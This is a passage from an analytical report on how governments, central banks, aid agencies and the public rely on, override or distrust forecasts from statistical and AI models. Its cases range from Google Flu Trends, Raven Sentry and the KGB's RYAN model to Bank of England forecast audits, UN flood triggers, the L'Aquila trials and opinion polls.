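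The other cause was that Google kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011 and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms in 2012. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people had flu. Alarming news coverage of the 2012–13 season may also have led healthy people to search. A model's good record can mislead if the meaning of its data changes.

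The mistake doesn't seem to have led to any disastrous decision. The CDC had kept its own surveillance running, so anyone could see within two weeks that Google's figures were too high. Google revised the system again in 2013 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

Abandoning the estimates altogether may have been a second mistake. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's figures were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, while a simple projection from old CDC data was off by 0.31. Combining the two cut the error to 0.23. Flu Trends was less accurate than the data it was supposed to improve on, but it still contained information that the CDC's reports lacked. People who had trusted it too much could have kept using it with regular corrections.

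### Raven Sentry

As American troops left Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020, military intelligence had fewer people and sensors to watch for attacks. Its staff in Kabul worked with outside engineers to build Raven Sentry, an AI system that estimated the risk of insurgent attacks on provincial and district centres. The system used news reports, social media, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks. Some patterns were simple. For example, attacks were more likely when it was warmer than 4°C, the moon was dim and there was no rain.

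Raven Sentry began with no track record. By October 2020, when the system put the chance of an attack at 80 to 90%, one followed about 70% of the time, according to The Economist in 2024. Thomas Spahr, an American colonel who had served on the intelligence staff, wrote in the US Army War College's journal that the system was about as accurate as human analysts but much faster.

The figure shows some overconfidence, and it doesn't count the attacks that came without a strong warning. But some of the false alarms may have been correct warnings, if insurgents called off an attack because the army had reinforced the town.

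Analysts used the warnings to decide where to look more closely with other intelligence sources, so a false alarm wasted some attention but didn't trigger a troop deployment by itself. Spahr credits commanders who tolerated early failures, and says the staff shortage gave people a reason to try the system. He also worries about automation bias and expects enemies to learn to deceive such systems.

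The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, when the Taliban took over the country. Its warnings of attacks on particular towns hadn't changed the course of the war. Raven Sentry is a useful example of people learning to rely on a conflict model, because attacks were frequent enough for analysts to check its warnings within days or weeks. The published account, though, comes largely from someone who served on the staff that built the model.

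### RYAN

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Soviet leadership that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Most public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015.

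According to the review, the model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. It gave American power a fixed value of 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. KGB experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a surprise attack at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks.

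The KGB's model measured the relative strength of the United States and the Soviet Union, not the probability of an attack. Analysts treated this as a measure of danger because they assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. Even an accurate score of 45 would have been no evidence that any American leader wanted a war. The model had no record of predicting surprise attacks, and couldn't have had one. Its weights reportedly came from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, which were a poor guide to a nuclear war.

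Soviet leaders may have trusted the model anyway. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that it appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers and the calculation looked scientific. The KGB reportedly sent the leaders results every month. But the Board admitted that the model's influence on the leaders' thinking was unclear, and found no evidence that they had based military plans on it.

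Popular accounts say RYAN helped bring the world close to nuclear war in November 1983. NATO was holding Able Archer 83, an exercise in which it practised releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the American review the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real.

Other historians doubt that RYAN could have played this part. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) concludes that it was far from operational at the time of the exercise. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) uses reconstructed files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, to argue that RYAN began in 1979 as a study of computers in intelligence work. It also argues that the KGB didn't start putting RYAN into operation until 1984 and may never have finished.

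Wolf's (1984) *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, one of those files, supports them. It was written nine months after the exercise and says that the KGB had set up a division to run the programme only that July. The two services were still discussing which signs of war to look for, and the head of the Stasi insisted that human agents remained the most important source. The KGB's representative, General Shapkin, warned that computer projects could fail if their designers hadn't worked out the basics. The note lists this warning among Shapkin's suggestions, although Jones and colleagues attribute it to Wolf as East German mockery of Soviet computing.

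Historians have made a strong case that RYAN did not cause the 1983 alert. Soviet leaders could still have feared an attack for other reasons, and the model could have added to their fears from 1984, when the score reached 45. RYAN was a dangerous idea because the KGB had reportedly tied a grave warning to a number that nobody could check, but there is little evidence that anyone acted on the number.

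American analysts made a different mistake about the same events, without using a computer. In 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of war was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. It recommended that analysts give two numbers for each plausible interpretation, one for how likely it was and one for how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda had been the most likely explanation, a modest chance that the fear was genuine would have been a good reason to run military exercises more carefully.

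### The warning-response gap

People who work on conflict prevention have complained for decades that warnings don't lead to timely action, a failure they call the warning-response gap. The gap existed long before anyone used machine learning to forecast wars. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told UN headquarters in New York that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi in the capital and suspected a plan to exterminate them. Headquarters refused to let Dallaire raid the weapons stores the informant had described, and the genocide began in April.

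Better forecasts alone wouldn't close such a gap. *Warning Without Response*, an analysis by Monnier, Benett and colleagues published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, blames poor incentives and officials' unwillingness to take risks more than weak evidence. Governments demand more certainty before they act, and crises already under way take up their attention and money. Humanitarian agencies alone were $32 billion short in 2025. In some places nobody has the people or equipment to respond quickly, however good the warning is. A warning system may also detect rising violence without explaining its causes, which leaves officials unsure what to do.

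Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund paper that estimated returns of $26 to $75 for each dollar spent on prevention in countries that have not yet had a conflict. If that is even roughly right, inaccurate forecasts can't be the main reason governments spend so little, because prevention would pay off even if they didn't know precisely where war was coming. But the estimate is for prevention in general, and doesn't show that a mediator or aid programme would have worked in any particular country a model flagged.

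In *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a brief for the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, Hirblinger (2026) argues that AI could widen the gap between warning and response even as it improves the warnings. Models often forecast risk for a whole country, which is little help to officials deciding which district to protect. The people who must respond rarely help design the systems and may lack the skills to use them. If a model gives a probability without reasons, someone still has to work out what is driving the conflict, and a shortage of people to do that could slow the response.

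Hirblinger also worries about false alarms, because designers tend to set their systems to predict too much conflict. One tool for forecasting conflicts over water uses a random forest and more than 80 variables, and its designers reported an accuracy of 86%. He is right that this may be less impressive than it sounds, since predicting peace everywhere would be more accurate if fewer than 14% of the places covered had conflicts.

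Hirblinger's argument is plausible, but he offers no case in which adding AI to a warning system delayed a response. Some of his objections apply less to AI forecasters, because they give reasons for their probabilities. However, officials who don't know a district would struggle to tell whether those reasons were wrong.

### Who uses VIEWS

Governments have had public machine forecasts of war for several years. One source is VIEWS, which forecasts best where fighting is already under way. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to the UN-backed fund that paid for some of the work in 2025, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but that the developers rarely learn how because of political sensitivities.

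In 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS data over 5,500 times from a UN humanitarian data site, and several organisations that work in crises include the forecasts in the information they give to decision-makers. When the fund asked how far the project had led to earlier or better-targeted help, PRIO gave it three out of five but explained that it had no way of finding out. The secrecy also makes the forecasts harder to judge, because the developers can't tell a false alarm from a warning that led a government to prevent a war.

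The fund also asked for at least three examples of decisions based on the project's work and their results, and PRIO gave four. One was a forecasting contest run by the Canadian military, and two were proposals still waiting for money or approval. The fourth was a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to build VIEWS forecasts into the rules for releasing money before a food crisis. The separate fund that would make these payments had not opened by the end of 2025.

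In September 2025 the German Foreign Office and a military university in Munich held a conference in Berlin for more than 120 people who work on crisis early warning. According to the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025), participants repeatedly said that models are valuable only if people can understand, trust and act on their output. Understanding, trust and action can each fail separately, and each failure needs a different remedy.

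### Distrust, will, money and options

The professional forecasters who neglected the yield curve are the best evidence that people can discount a good model even when they have nothing to lose by using it. They only had to write down a different probability, which required no budget or political support. The survey publishes their answers without their names, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment. Some mixture of distrust, habit and confidence in their own judgement must explain most of their neglect.

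Bernanke's case is similar but less clear. The Federal Reserve could have stopped raising rates in March 2006, and he gave public reasons for doubting the signal. But the Federal Reserve was also worried about inflation, so it might have raised rates even if he had fully believed a 30% chance of recession. In 2022 and 2023 it kept raising rates while many economists thought a recession likely, and inflation was the obvious reason.

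Distrust of machines can't fully explain the gap in conflict prevention, because in Rwanda the warning came from a general in the country. UN officials doubted the informant, but they also feared another disaster like Somalia, where 18 American soldiers had died in a single battle a few months earlier. Raven Sentry's users, by contrast, could check its warnings quickly, and the easiest response was to look more closely at one town.

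A government that ignored VIEWS forecasts might have disbelieved them, or believed them and lacked the money, the will or any useful option. There isn't enough evidence to tell which. Monnier and colleagues may well be right to put most of the blame on incentives, but they report no evidence of what officials believed when they failed to act.

A foreign ministry could find out whether its officials believe a model's forecast of war by having them write down their own probability after seeing it. If the model gives 30% and they write 5%, they don't believe it. If they write 30% and do nothing, better evidence about the model is unlikely to make them act. The FAO's project could provide another test once money is available. If a forecast releases funds automatically, officials' doubts and ministers' reluctance can't delay them. Any failure to prevent hunger would then have to come from a bad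 forecast, too little money or a lack of anything useful to spend it on.

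## Rules institutions use to limit or bind themselves to machine forecasts

An institution can decide before a crisis how much it will rely on a model's forecasts. It can weigh them alongside other advice, or let a forecast trigger funding without anyone's approval. Between these extremes, some institutions test a model before relying on it, and some record each time someone overrules it. Rules that protect an institution from acting on bad forecasts usually also make it easier to ignore good ones.

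### Advice with a person responsible

The most cautious rule is to leave every decision to a person, as the National Hurricane Center does with DeepMind's model. At a 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School, Juliette Kayyem defended this rule by comparing disaster forecasts with autonomous weapons.

Kayyem also argued that officials should judge disaster management by the harm it avoids, so 4,000 deaths would be a success if 100,000 people would otherwise have died. By that standard, a rule that gives a person the final decision is justified only if it reduces harm, or if having someone answerable is worth some extra harm. Assessing the rule therefore requires evidence about how well people make those decisions.

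*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and decide to disregard it. Suppliers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

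Most forecasts of wars and markets will fall outside the rule even then. The Act lists the high-risk uses of stand-alone systems, which include hiring, education, border control and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. The list covers a bank's model of whether a customer will repay a loan, but not its model of whether the economy will shrink or a foreign ministry's model of civil war. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry's war model would be exempt even if war forecasting were on the list.

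Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's duty on awareness of automation bias will work well even where it applies. The duty falls mainly on suppliers, but automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. For example, a border guard whom the supplier has warned about the bias may still have only two minutes for each case. They also expect courts to struggle to enforce a duty about awareness.

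Article 14 is also one-sided. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. It lets overseers reject a system's output without requiring anyone to check whether the rejections improve results, so an overseer could reject every good forecast and still comply fully.

### Validation before use

Bank supervisors want evidence that a model works before anyone relies on it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, to replace guidance from 2011. Under the guidance, a bank should examine a model's assumptions, compare its forecasts with what happened and keep checking after the model goes into use. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed.

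Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it takes precautions, such as limiting what it uses the model for. A ministry would face the same pressure in a crisis, when it would have the least time to check whether its model worked.

The guidance is weak in two ways. Banks don't have to follow it, and supervisors won't criticise them merely for not doing so, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing fast, so it covers a bank's old regression model but not a forecaster built on language models. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information about how banks use AI. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, see a general softening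 of rules on algorithmic decisions since 2024 in the United States, the EU and China. The bank guidance and the EU's postponement fit that pattern.

The regulators give no figures on whether validation has improved banks' decisions. The Bank of England has published more about how its own model performs with and without human judgement.

### The Bank of England's adjustments

British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that other central banks had done about as badly and that large errors were probably inevitable given the shocks to the economy.

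Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank combined its main economic model, COMPASS, with human judgement. Staff built each forecast by making small changes to the previous one, and used judgements that "paper over problems with the models". If a model keeps underpredicting wages and staff keep correcting the predictions by hand, the published forecast may look fine for years while nobody repairs the model. He recommended that staff regularly trace large errors to their sources, including faulty judgements.

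The Bank of England responded with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which compares the Bank's published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with what the COMPASS model would have predicted alone. The table shows the model's typical error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means that the Bank was more accurate.

| Forecast | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
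|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Growth in output | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Growth in wages | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The Bank was far better than COMPASS at estimating current inflation and output. Some of that advantage came from other statistical models that use newer data, but the Bank also credits its staff's judgement about output during the pandemic, when the models had no similar past event to draw on. For forecasts two or three years ahead, the other models and the staff's judgement made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat favours COMPASS, because the Bank tested a later version that it had improved using the experience of recent years.

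The Bank's forecasters made errors about three times as large as those of a very simple formula, which used only past unemployment, when predicting unemployment for the current quarter. The Bank says this was partly because its forecasts depended on the end date of the government's pandemic job-support scheme, which the government changed repeatedly.

The Bank made some adjustments to avoid sending markets the wrong signal, rather than to make its forecasts more accurate. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), one of the officials who set interest rates, explains that the forecast assumes rates will follow the path that financial markets expect. If that path is too high, the model predicts inflation below the 2% target, which signals to markets that the Bank wants lower rates. Policymakers who didn't want to send that signal adjusted the forecast, sometimes substantially. Taylor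 thinks this helps to explain why the forecasts kept missing in the same direction from early 2025 to early 2026. Those forecasts had relied on extra demand that never appeared.

The Bank has since reduced the forecast's authority. It used to be the rate-setters' "best collective judgement" and is now a baseline that most of them consider reasonable. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenarios may be more honest when a war or pandemic has just begun, but without probabilities they can't be scored, so nobody can later tell whether the model or the rate-setters forecast better. Taylor wants future forecasts to use more judgement and fewer mechanical assumptions. Whether that would help depends on whose judgement is used and on which questions, and an institution can learn this only by scoring the judgement separately.

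### Scoring every override

In its guidance, the OCC (2011) told banks to record why staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, and to "track and analyze override performance". If overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed repair. The 2026 guidance no longer mentions overrides.

Companies that forecast sales have a similar audit called "forecast value added". They save the forecast at every stage and measure how much each stage reduces the error. Suppose that assuming next month's sales will equal this month's gives an average error of 30%. Software cuts the error to 22%, adding 8 points of value, but a planner's changes raise it to 25%, removing 3 of those points. The company should then use the software's forecast and assign the planner other work. The consultant Steve Morlidge reported in 2014 that about half the forecasts he examined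 from eight companies were less accurate than assuming no change.

A ministry could audit its staff's overrides in the same way. Suppose its model gives each of 40 countries a 20% chance of conflict and the staff lower each forecast to 5%. If conflict breaks out in eight countries, the model's Brier score is 0.16 and the staff's is 0.1825, so the overrides made the forecasts less accurate. If it breaks out in only two, the scores are 0.07 and 0.0475, so the overrides improved accuracy by the same amount. With five conflicts, the scores are equal. Foresight (2026), a magazine for professional forecasters, has published proposals for extending these audits to probability forecasts.

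These audits can't show whether a customer would have repaid a loan that the bank's model approved but an employee refused. The OCC also warned in 2011 that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for lending is therefore more likely to challenge the model's refusals than its approvals. An audit limited to overrides would miss the bad approvals that the officer accepted, so it should also examine cases in which nobody intervened.

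Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of whether companies forecast better after they start scoring overrides.

### Triggers that release money

Aid agencies and donors can bind themselves to a forecast by setting a trigger. They agree in advance on a threshold, a plan and a source of money, and the agencies start work when the forecast crosses the threshold. The UN calls this "anticipatory action" and has used it for floods, droughts, storms and disease outbreaks.

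In Bangladesh in 2020, the UN used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna river. Agencies would begin preparing when a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance, about ten days ahead, of a one-in-five-year flood. The UN would release money when Bangladesh's own forecast, about five days ahead, showed the river rising 85 centimetres above the official danger level. Both conditions were met that July. The UN released about $5 million, and the World Food Programme sent roughly $53 each to more than 23,000 households, many before the flood peaked.

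The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that received nothing. Those with the money were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. This is strong evidence that early cash helps. It doesn't show that an automatic trigger works better than an official using the same forecast, and because the flood came, the study couldn't measure the cost of false alarms.

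A fund with enough money for only one payment may need a threshold higher than the probability at which acting is worth its cost. Suppose that acting is worthwhile at a 15% chance of flooding and today's forecast is 20%. If there is an even chance of a 60% forecast before the fund expires, waiting gives a 30% chance of spending the money on a real flood, compared with 20% for acting today. The fund should wait, even though acting today would be better than never acting. A higher threshold also leaves less time to act, since forecast probabilities often rise high enough only when the danger is close.

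The threshold should also be based on something that matters to the people at risk. In the Philippines, the typhoon trigger requires more than a 50% chance that a storm will damage 80,000 houses in a particular area, according to the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, which designs triggers for the UN's humanitarian office. The number of damaged houses gives agencies a fair idea of how much shelter people will need.

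### Triggers for conflict

UN officials asked the Centre whether conflict forecasts could release money in the same way. In 2022 the Centre found "insufficient justification for exclusively relying on conflict prediction models". The models were poor at predicting new conflicts, and they predicted violence rather than the need for aid. Some counted a single death in a month as conflict, and nobody could reliably convert predicted deaths into the number of people who would need food or shelter.

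The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data pointed out that a model can estimate risk well and still be a poor trigger for releasing money. Suppose a model correctly gives each of ten peaceful countries a 20% chance of war, and two of them go to war. A 50% trigger would release no money. A 15% trigger would release it in all ten countries, including the eight that stay at peace. No threshold can pick out the two countries, because all ten have the same estimated risk. Such forecasts are better suited to spreading modest amounts of prevention money across all ten.

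The Centre recommended forecasting sudden changes in violence and their effects on people, and trying superforecasters and prediction markets. PRIO has since taken up part of this work. It forecasts deaths through VIEWS and is developing forecasts of how many people will need help, but a shortage of resources has delayed the new forecasts and may make them less ambitious.

PRIO's project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization includes work on "parametric insurance" for food crises caused by conflict. This insurance pays a fixed amount when an agreed index crosses a threshold, instead of waiting for someone to assess the damage as ordinary insurance does. That makes it much faster and avoids sending assessors into a war zone. But the index can be wrong, so people in a district where few deaths were predicted may go hungry and receive nothing.

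When payments depend on conflict forecasts, a government can affect both the fighting and the reports of deaths used to make the forecasts, whereas it can't cause a drought to collect a payment. Paying aid agencies instead of governments would weaken the incentive to manipulate the forecasts.

### The L'Aquila trials

Officials may have to answer in court for how they describe a forecast. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician added to their fear by predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. On 31 March, six scientists met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. The scientists thought a large earthquake was unlikely but couldn't rule one out. De Bernardinis told a television reporter that there was no danger, and that the tremors were a good sign because they released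 energy. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

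The courts ultimately blamed the person who had turned "unlikely" into "no danger". They didn't punish anyone for failing to predict the earthquake or evacuate the city. An evacuation probably wouldn't have been justified. In 2010 the seismologist Thessa van Stiphout and colleagues estimated that the tremors had greatly raised the chance of a large earthquake, but not enough to make an evacuation worth the cost. Telling families honestly that there was a small risk would have let them decide for themselves whether to sleep in the car.

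This was one case in one country, and the officials had no probability from a model to understate. If a model had produced one, prosecutors could have compared it with the public statement, making it much riskier for officials to reassure people. Officials might then exaggerate the danger. In January 2013, three months after the first convictions, a warning of further tremors led thousands of people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany to spend a night outside their homes, and no large earthquake came. Fear of prosecution may have played a part, though the officials could also have been cautious for good reasons.

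### Whether a human check helps

Supporters of human oversight expect people to catch a model's mistakes, while critics expect them to accept its bad forecasts and reject its good ones. In 2022, Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought that oversight rules give governments an excuse to use algorithms they shouldn't use. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt it.

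Whether it helps to let an official veto payments depends on how well the official can tell false alarms from real ones. Suppose a flood trigger goes off 20 times and a flood follows 10 of those times. Each payment costs 1 unit, and early help saves 3 units if the flood comes.

| Rule | Payments | Saved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Veto stops 6 false alarms and 2 real warnings | 12 | 24 | 12 |
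| Veto stops 6 false alarms and 4 real warnings | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Veto stops 6 false alarms and 2 real warnings, but the review delays help | 12 | 20 | 8 |

Stopping a false alarm saves 1 unit and stopping a real warning loses 2, so the official has to stop more than twice as many false alarms as real warnings for her decisions to help. In the last row she does this, but the review takes so long that early help saves only 2.5 units per flood, and the review does more harm than good.

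The Bank of England's record suggests that people are most useful when they have fresh information that the model lacks, as they did early in the pandemic. Their general sense of where the economy was heading in two or three years added almost nothing. Similarly, clinicians and sales planners improve on a formula when they know a specific and important fact, but make its predictions worse when they adjust them on weaker grounds. This supports giving officials only a narrow right to override forecasts. An official who rejects a forecast should have to name the fact the model missed, within a deadline and before the outcome is known.

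Wars are too rare for a ministry to learn from its record whether overruling the model helps. It can limit the damage by giving the model less authority where a mistake would do more harm, as the UN did in Bangladesh when it set a lower threshold for starting preparations than for spending the money. A forecast putting the chance of war above 10% could automatically require the embassy to update its list of families and reserve seats on commercial flights. The minister would still have to order the evacuation or sign a dated note explaining why not.

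## Surveys and public argument over whose forecasts to trust

A minister can order an evacuation because of a model's forecast, but families still have to agree to leave, and voters may later ask whether the minister was right to act on it. Polls about machine forecasts have mostly asked about the weather. Nobody seems to have published a poll on whether people would believe an AI forecast of a war or an epidemic.

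### Polls on weather and markets

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, surveyed more than 6,000 adults and reported the results in *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and 45% thought AI forecasts were.

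Some of that gap is uncertainty rather than distrust. According to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, about a fifth of people said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while under 1% said this about physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, compared with about 79% for physics-based ones. Leaving out the "don't knows" therefore narrows the gap by roughly a third. The study's lead author, Edward Pope, calls the rest "rational scepticism", because AI forecasts aren't routinely available to the public. People were comparing them with physics-based forecasts, which they had used for decades.

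Survey answers about AI forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 74% of whom wanted AI to play at least a small role in weather forecasting. Someone can want that and still not trust an AI forecast alone. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,100 Americans in December which was more reliable at forecasting the weather, 5% chose algorithms, 28% chose human meteorologists and 45% said both were equally accurate. But when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans four months later how capable AI was at predicting weather patterns, 33% said it was better than professionals. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months. "AI" may sound more impressive than "algorithms", and the second question included "somewhat better" as an answer.

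The table compares the April 2026 answers with those from an August poll of 1,122 Americans by YouGov (2025).

| AI compared with professionals | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, now (April 2026) | 33% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Stock market, now (April 2026) | 26% | 23% | 27% | 25% |
| Weather, in ten years (August 2025) | 48% | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Weather, in ten years (April 2026) | 40% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
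| Stock market, in ten years (August 2025) | 41% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Stock market, in ten years (April 2026) | 32% | 21% | 24% | 23% |

Expectations of AI seem to have fallen while AI forecasters were improving quickly. For the weather, much of the change came from people becoming unsure. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting AI to be better fell only from 54% to 51%. For the stock market, that share fell from 50% to 42%, which is stronger evidence of a real decline. However, YouGov asked each person about only 15 of 22 abilities in 2026, so each figure from that year is based on roughly 750 people and has a wider margin of error.

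### What people say and what they do

People don't always use the sources they trust most. The Commercial Record's *Adults using AI for financial help but few trust it* (2026) describes a Gallup poll of 5,075 Americans aged 21 and over. About 80% had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only a third of those who had sought advice had gone to one, while 73% had relied on their own internet research. *Gallup Poll Finds Some Turning to AI For Financial Guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that about 30% of adults had at least some confidence in AI for managing money, and only 3% had a great deal. Even so, about one in five of those who sought advice had asked an AI system. Financial advice isn't the same as a market forecast, but free answers at any hour are attractive for both.

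Health polls have found the same mismatch. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 Americans in which 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% reported relying on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. That figure may cover only people who use AI.

Weather forecasts may be the clearest example, because people rarely know how they are made. In the December poll, 91% of people who used weather apps called them very or somewhat accurate. Those apps mostly show the output of computer models, so many people who wouldn't choose an algorithm over a meteorologist check an algorithm's forecast every morning.

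People may also trust the organisation that issues a forecast without thinking about its method. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about the warning and 97% of those said they had acted on it. Some may have exaggerated, but even a much lower figure would be high for a public that supposedly doubts new forecasting methods. If the Met Office later used AI to produce such a warning, most people would probably respond the same way. A serious error could then reduce the trust in the Met Office that led people to act.

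The public is much less willing to let AI make decisions. In the Pew survey, 60% opposed giving AI a role in deciding how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). In Britain, YouGov found that 72% wouldn't trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. A ministry would therefore face less public resistance if it used a model for advice than if it let the model trigger an evacuation.

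### Alexander's case for AI forecasts

In July 2026 Alexander argued that AI forecasts could gain an authority that superforecasters never had, partly because they are cheap. He also expects AI forecasters to become recognisable brands. An official who cites a superforecaster has to explain what one is and perhaps recommend a book by Tetlock, whereas everyone in American politics already knows the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver can't answer everyone's questions, but an AI forecaster with a similar reputation could.

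Alexander thinks people will also accept precise numbers more readily from a machine. A person who gives a candidate an 11% chance seems to be faking precision, but science fiction has led people to expect such exact figures from computers. And he thinks people may be somewhat less likely to suspect a machine of disliking the candidate.

The polls give this last claim little support. YouGov found that 32% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trusted it not much or not at all. Human experts might have been trusted even less, but YouGov didn't ask about them.

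Alexander hopes AI will slowly rebuild respect for expertise. He thinks experts damaged that respect with a few very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and that AI could restore it by making some very good calls over the next several years. He is pessimistic about any quicker effect, because governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and one more expert may not stop them. He also sees clever people post false claims online that a chatbot could have corrected in a moment.

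If the public judges AI forecasters by a few famous predictions, an excellent system could lose people's trust after one conspicuous miss. A mediocre system that predicts a crash every year could gain their trust when a crash finally happens.

### The treaty forecast

Even an enthusiast may reject an unwelcome forecast. Alexander dismissed the forecasts that gave an AI treaty a 1% and a 2.2% chance as outside the systems' range. His best reason was that AI experts, including people in his own movement, had previously predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will advance, they may also underestimate how soon it will frighten governments into a treaty.

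But the treaty also depends on diplomacy, where AI experts have no such record. And Alexander seemed satisfied with the forecasts about colds, although that question was also long-range and about an unusual project. It would be fairer to decide which questions are out of range before seeing the answers.

He could also have believed the forecasts and kept supporting the campaign. Suppose $10 million would raise the treaty's chance from 1% to 1.5%. The money would be well spent if the treaty were worth more than $2 billion, and a supporter who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe would easily accept that it is. Donors need to know how much their money would change the probability, and neither forecast included an estimate of this.

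### Power and the practice of forecasting

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* is about prediction and power, distrusts forecasts for a different reason. Harford quotes her remark that you can be sure where someone will be tomorrow only if you force them to be there. He is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that would make such forecasts.

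Suppose a technology company's forecaster gives a smaller rival a 40% chance of bankruptcy. Banks respond by raising the rival's interest rate, and the rival fails. The forecast now scores well, and the company has one fewer competitor. The problem isn't unique to AI, since credit-rating agencies can do similar damage, but it would be more serious if most governments and banks bought their forecasts from the same two or three companies. Véliz's remark is a good reason to ask who gains from a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is inaccurate.

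Harford's other objection is that people who leave forecasting to a machine miss out on the thinking involved, even if its forecasts are honest and accurate. He compares this to having a chatbot write an essay, where the person who asked for it misses the thinking that writing requires, however good the result. Scenario planning makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation.

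This is a good argument for making forecasts, but not for acting on the less accurate forecast. A ministry could have its staff write down their own probabilities and reasons before they see the model's. This would take some staff time but preserve most of the benefit Harford describes. It would also keep them in practice in case the model failed or its supplier withdrew it.

### The Millennium Prize miss

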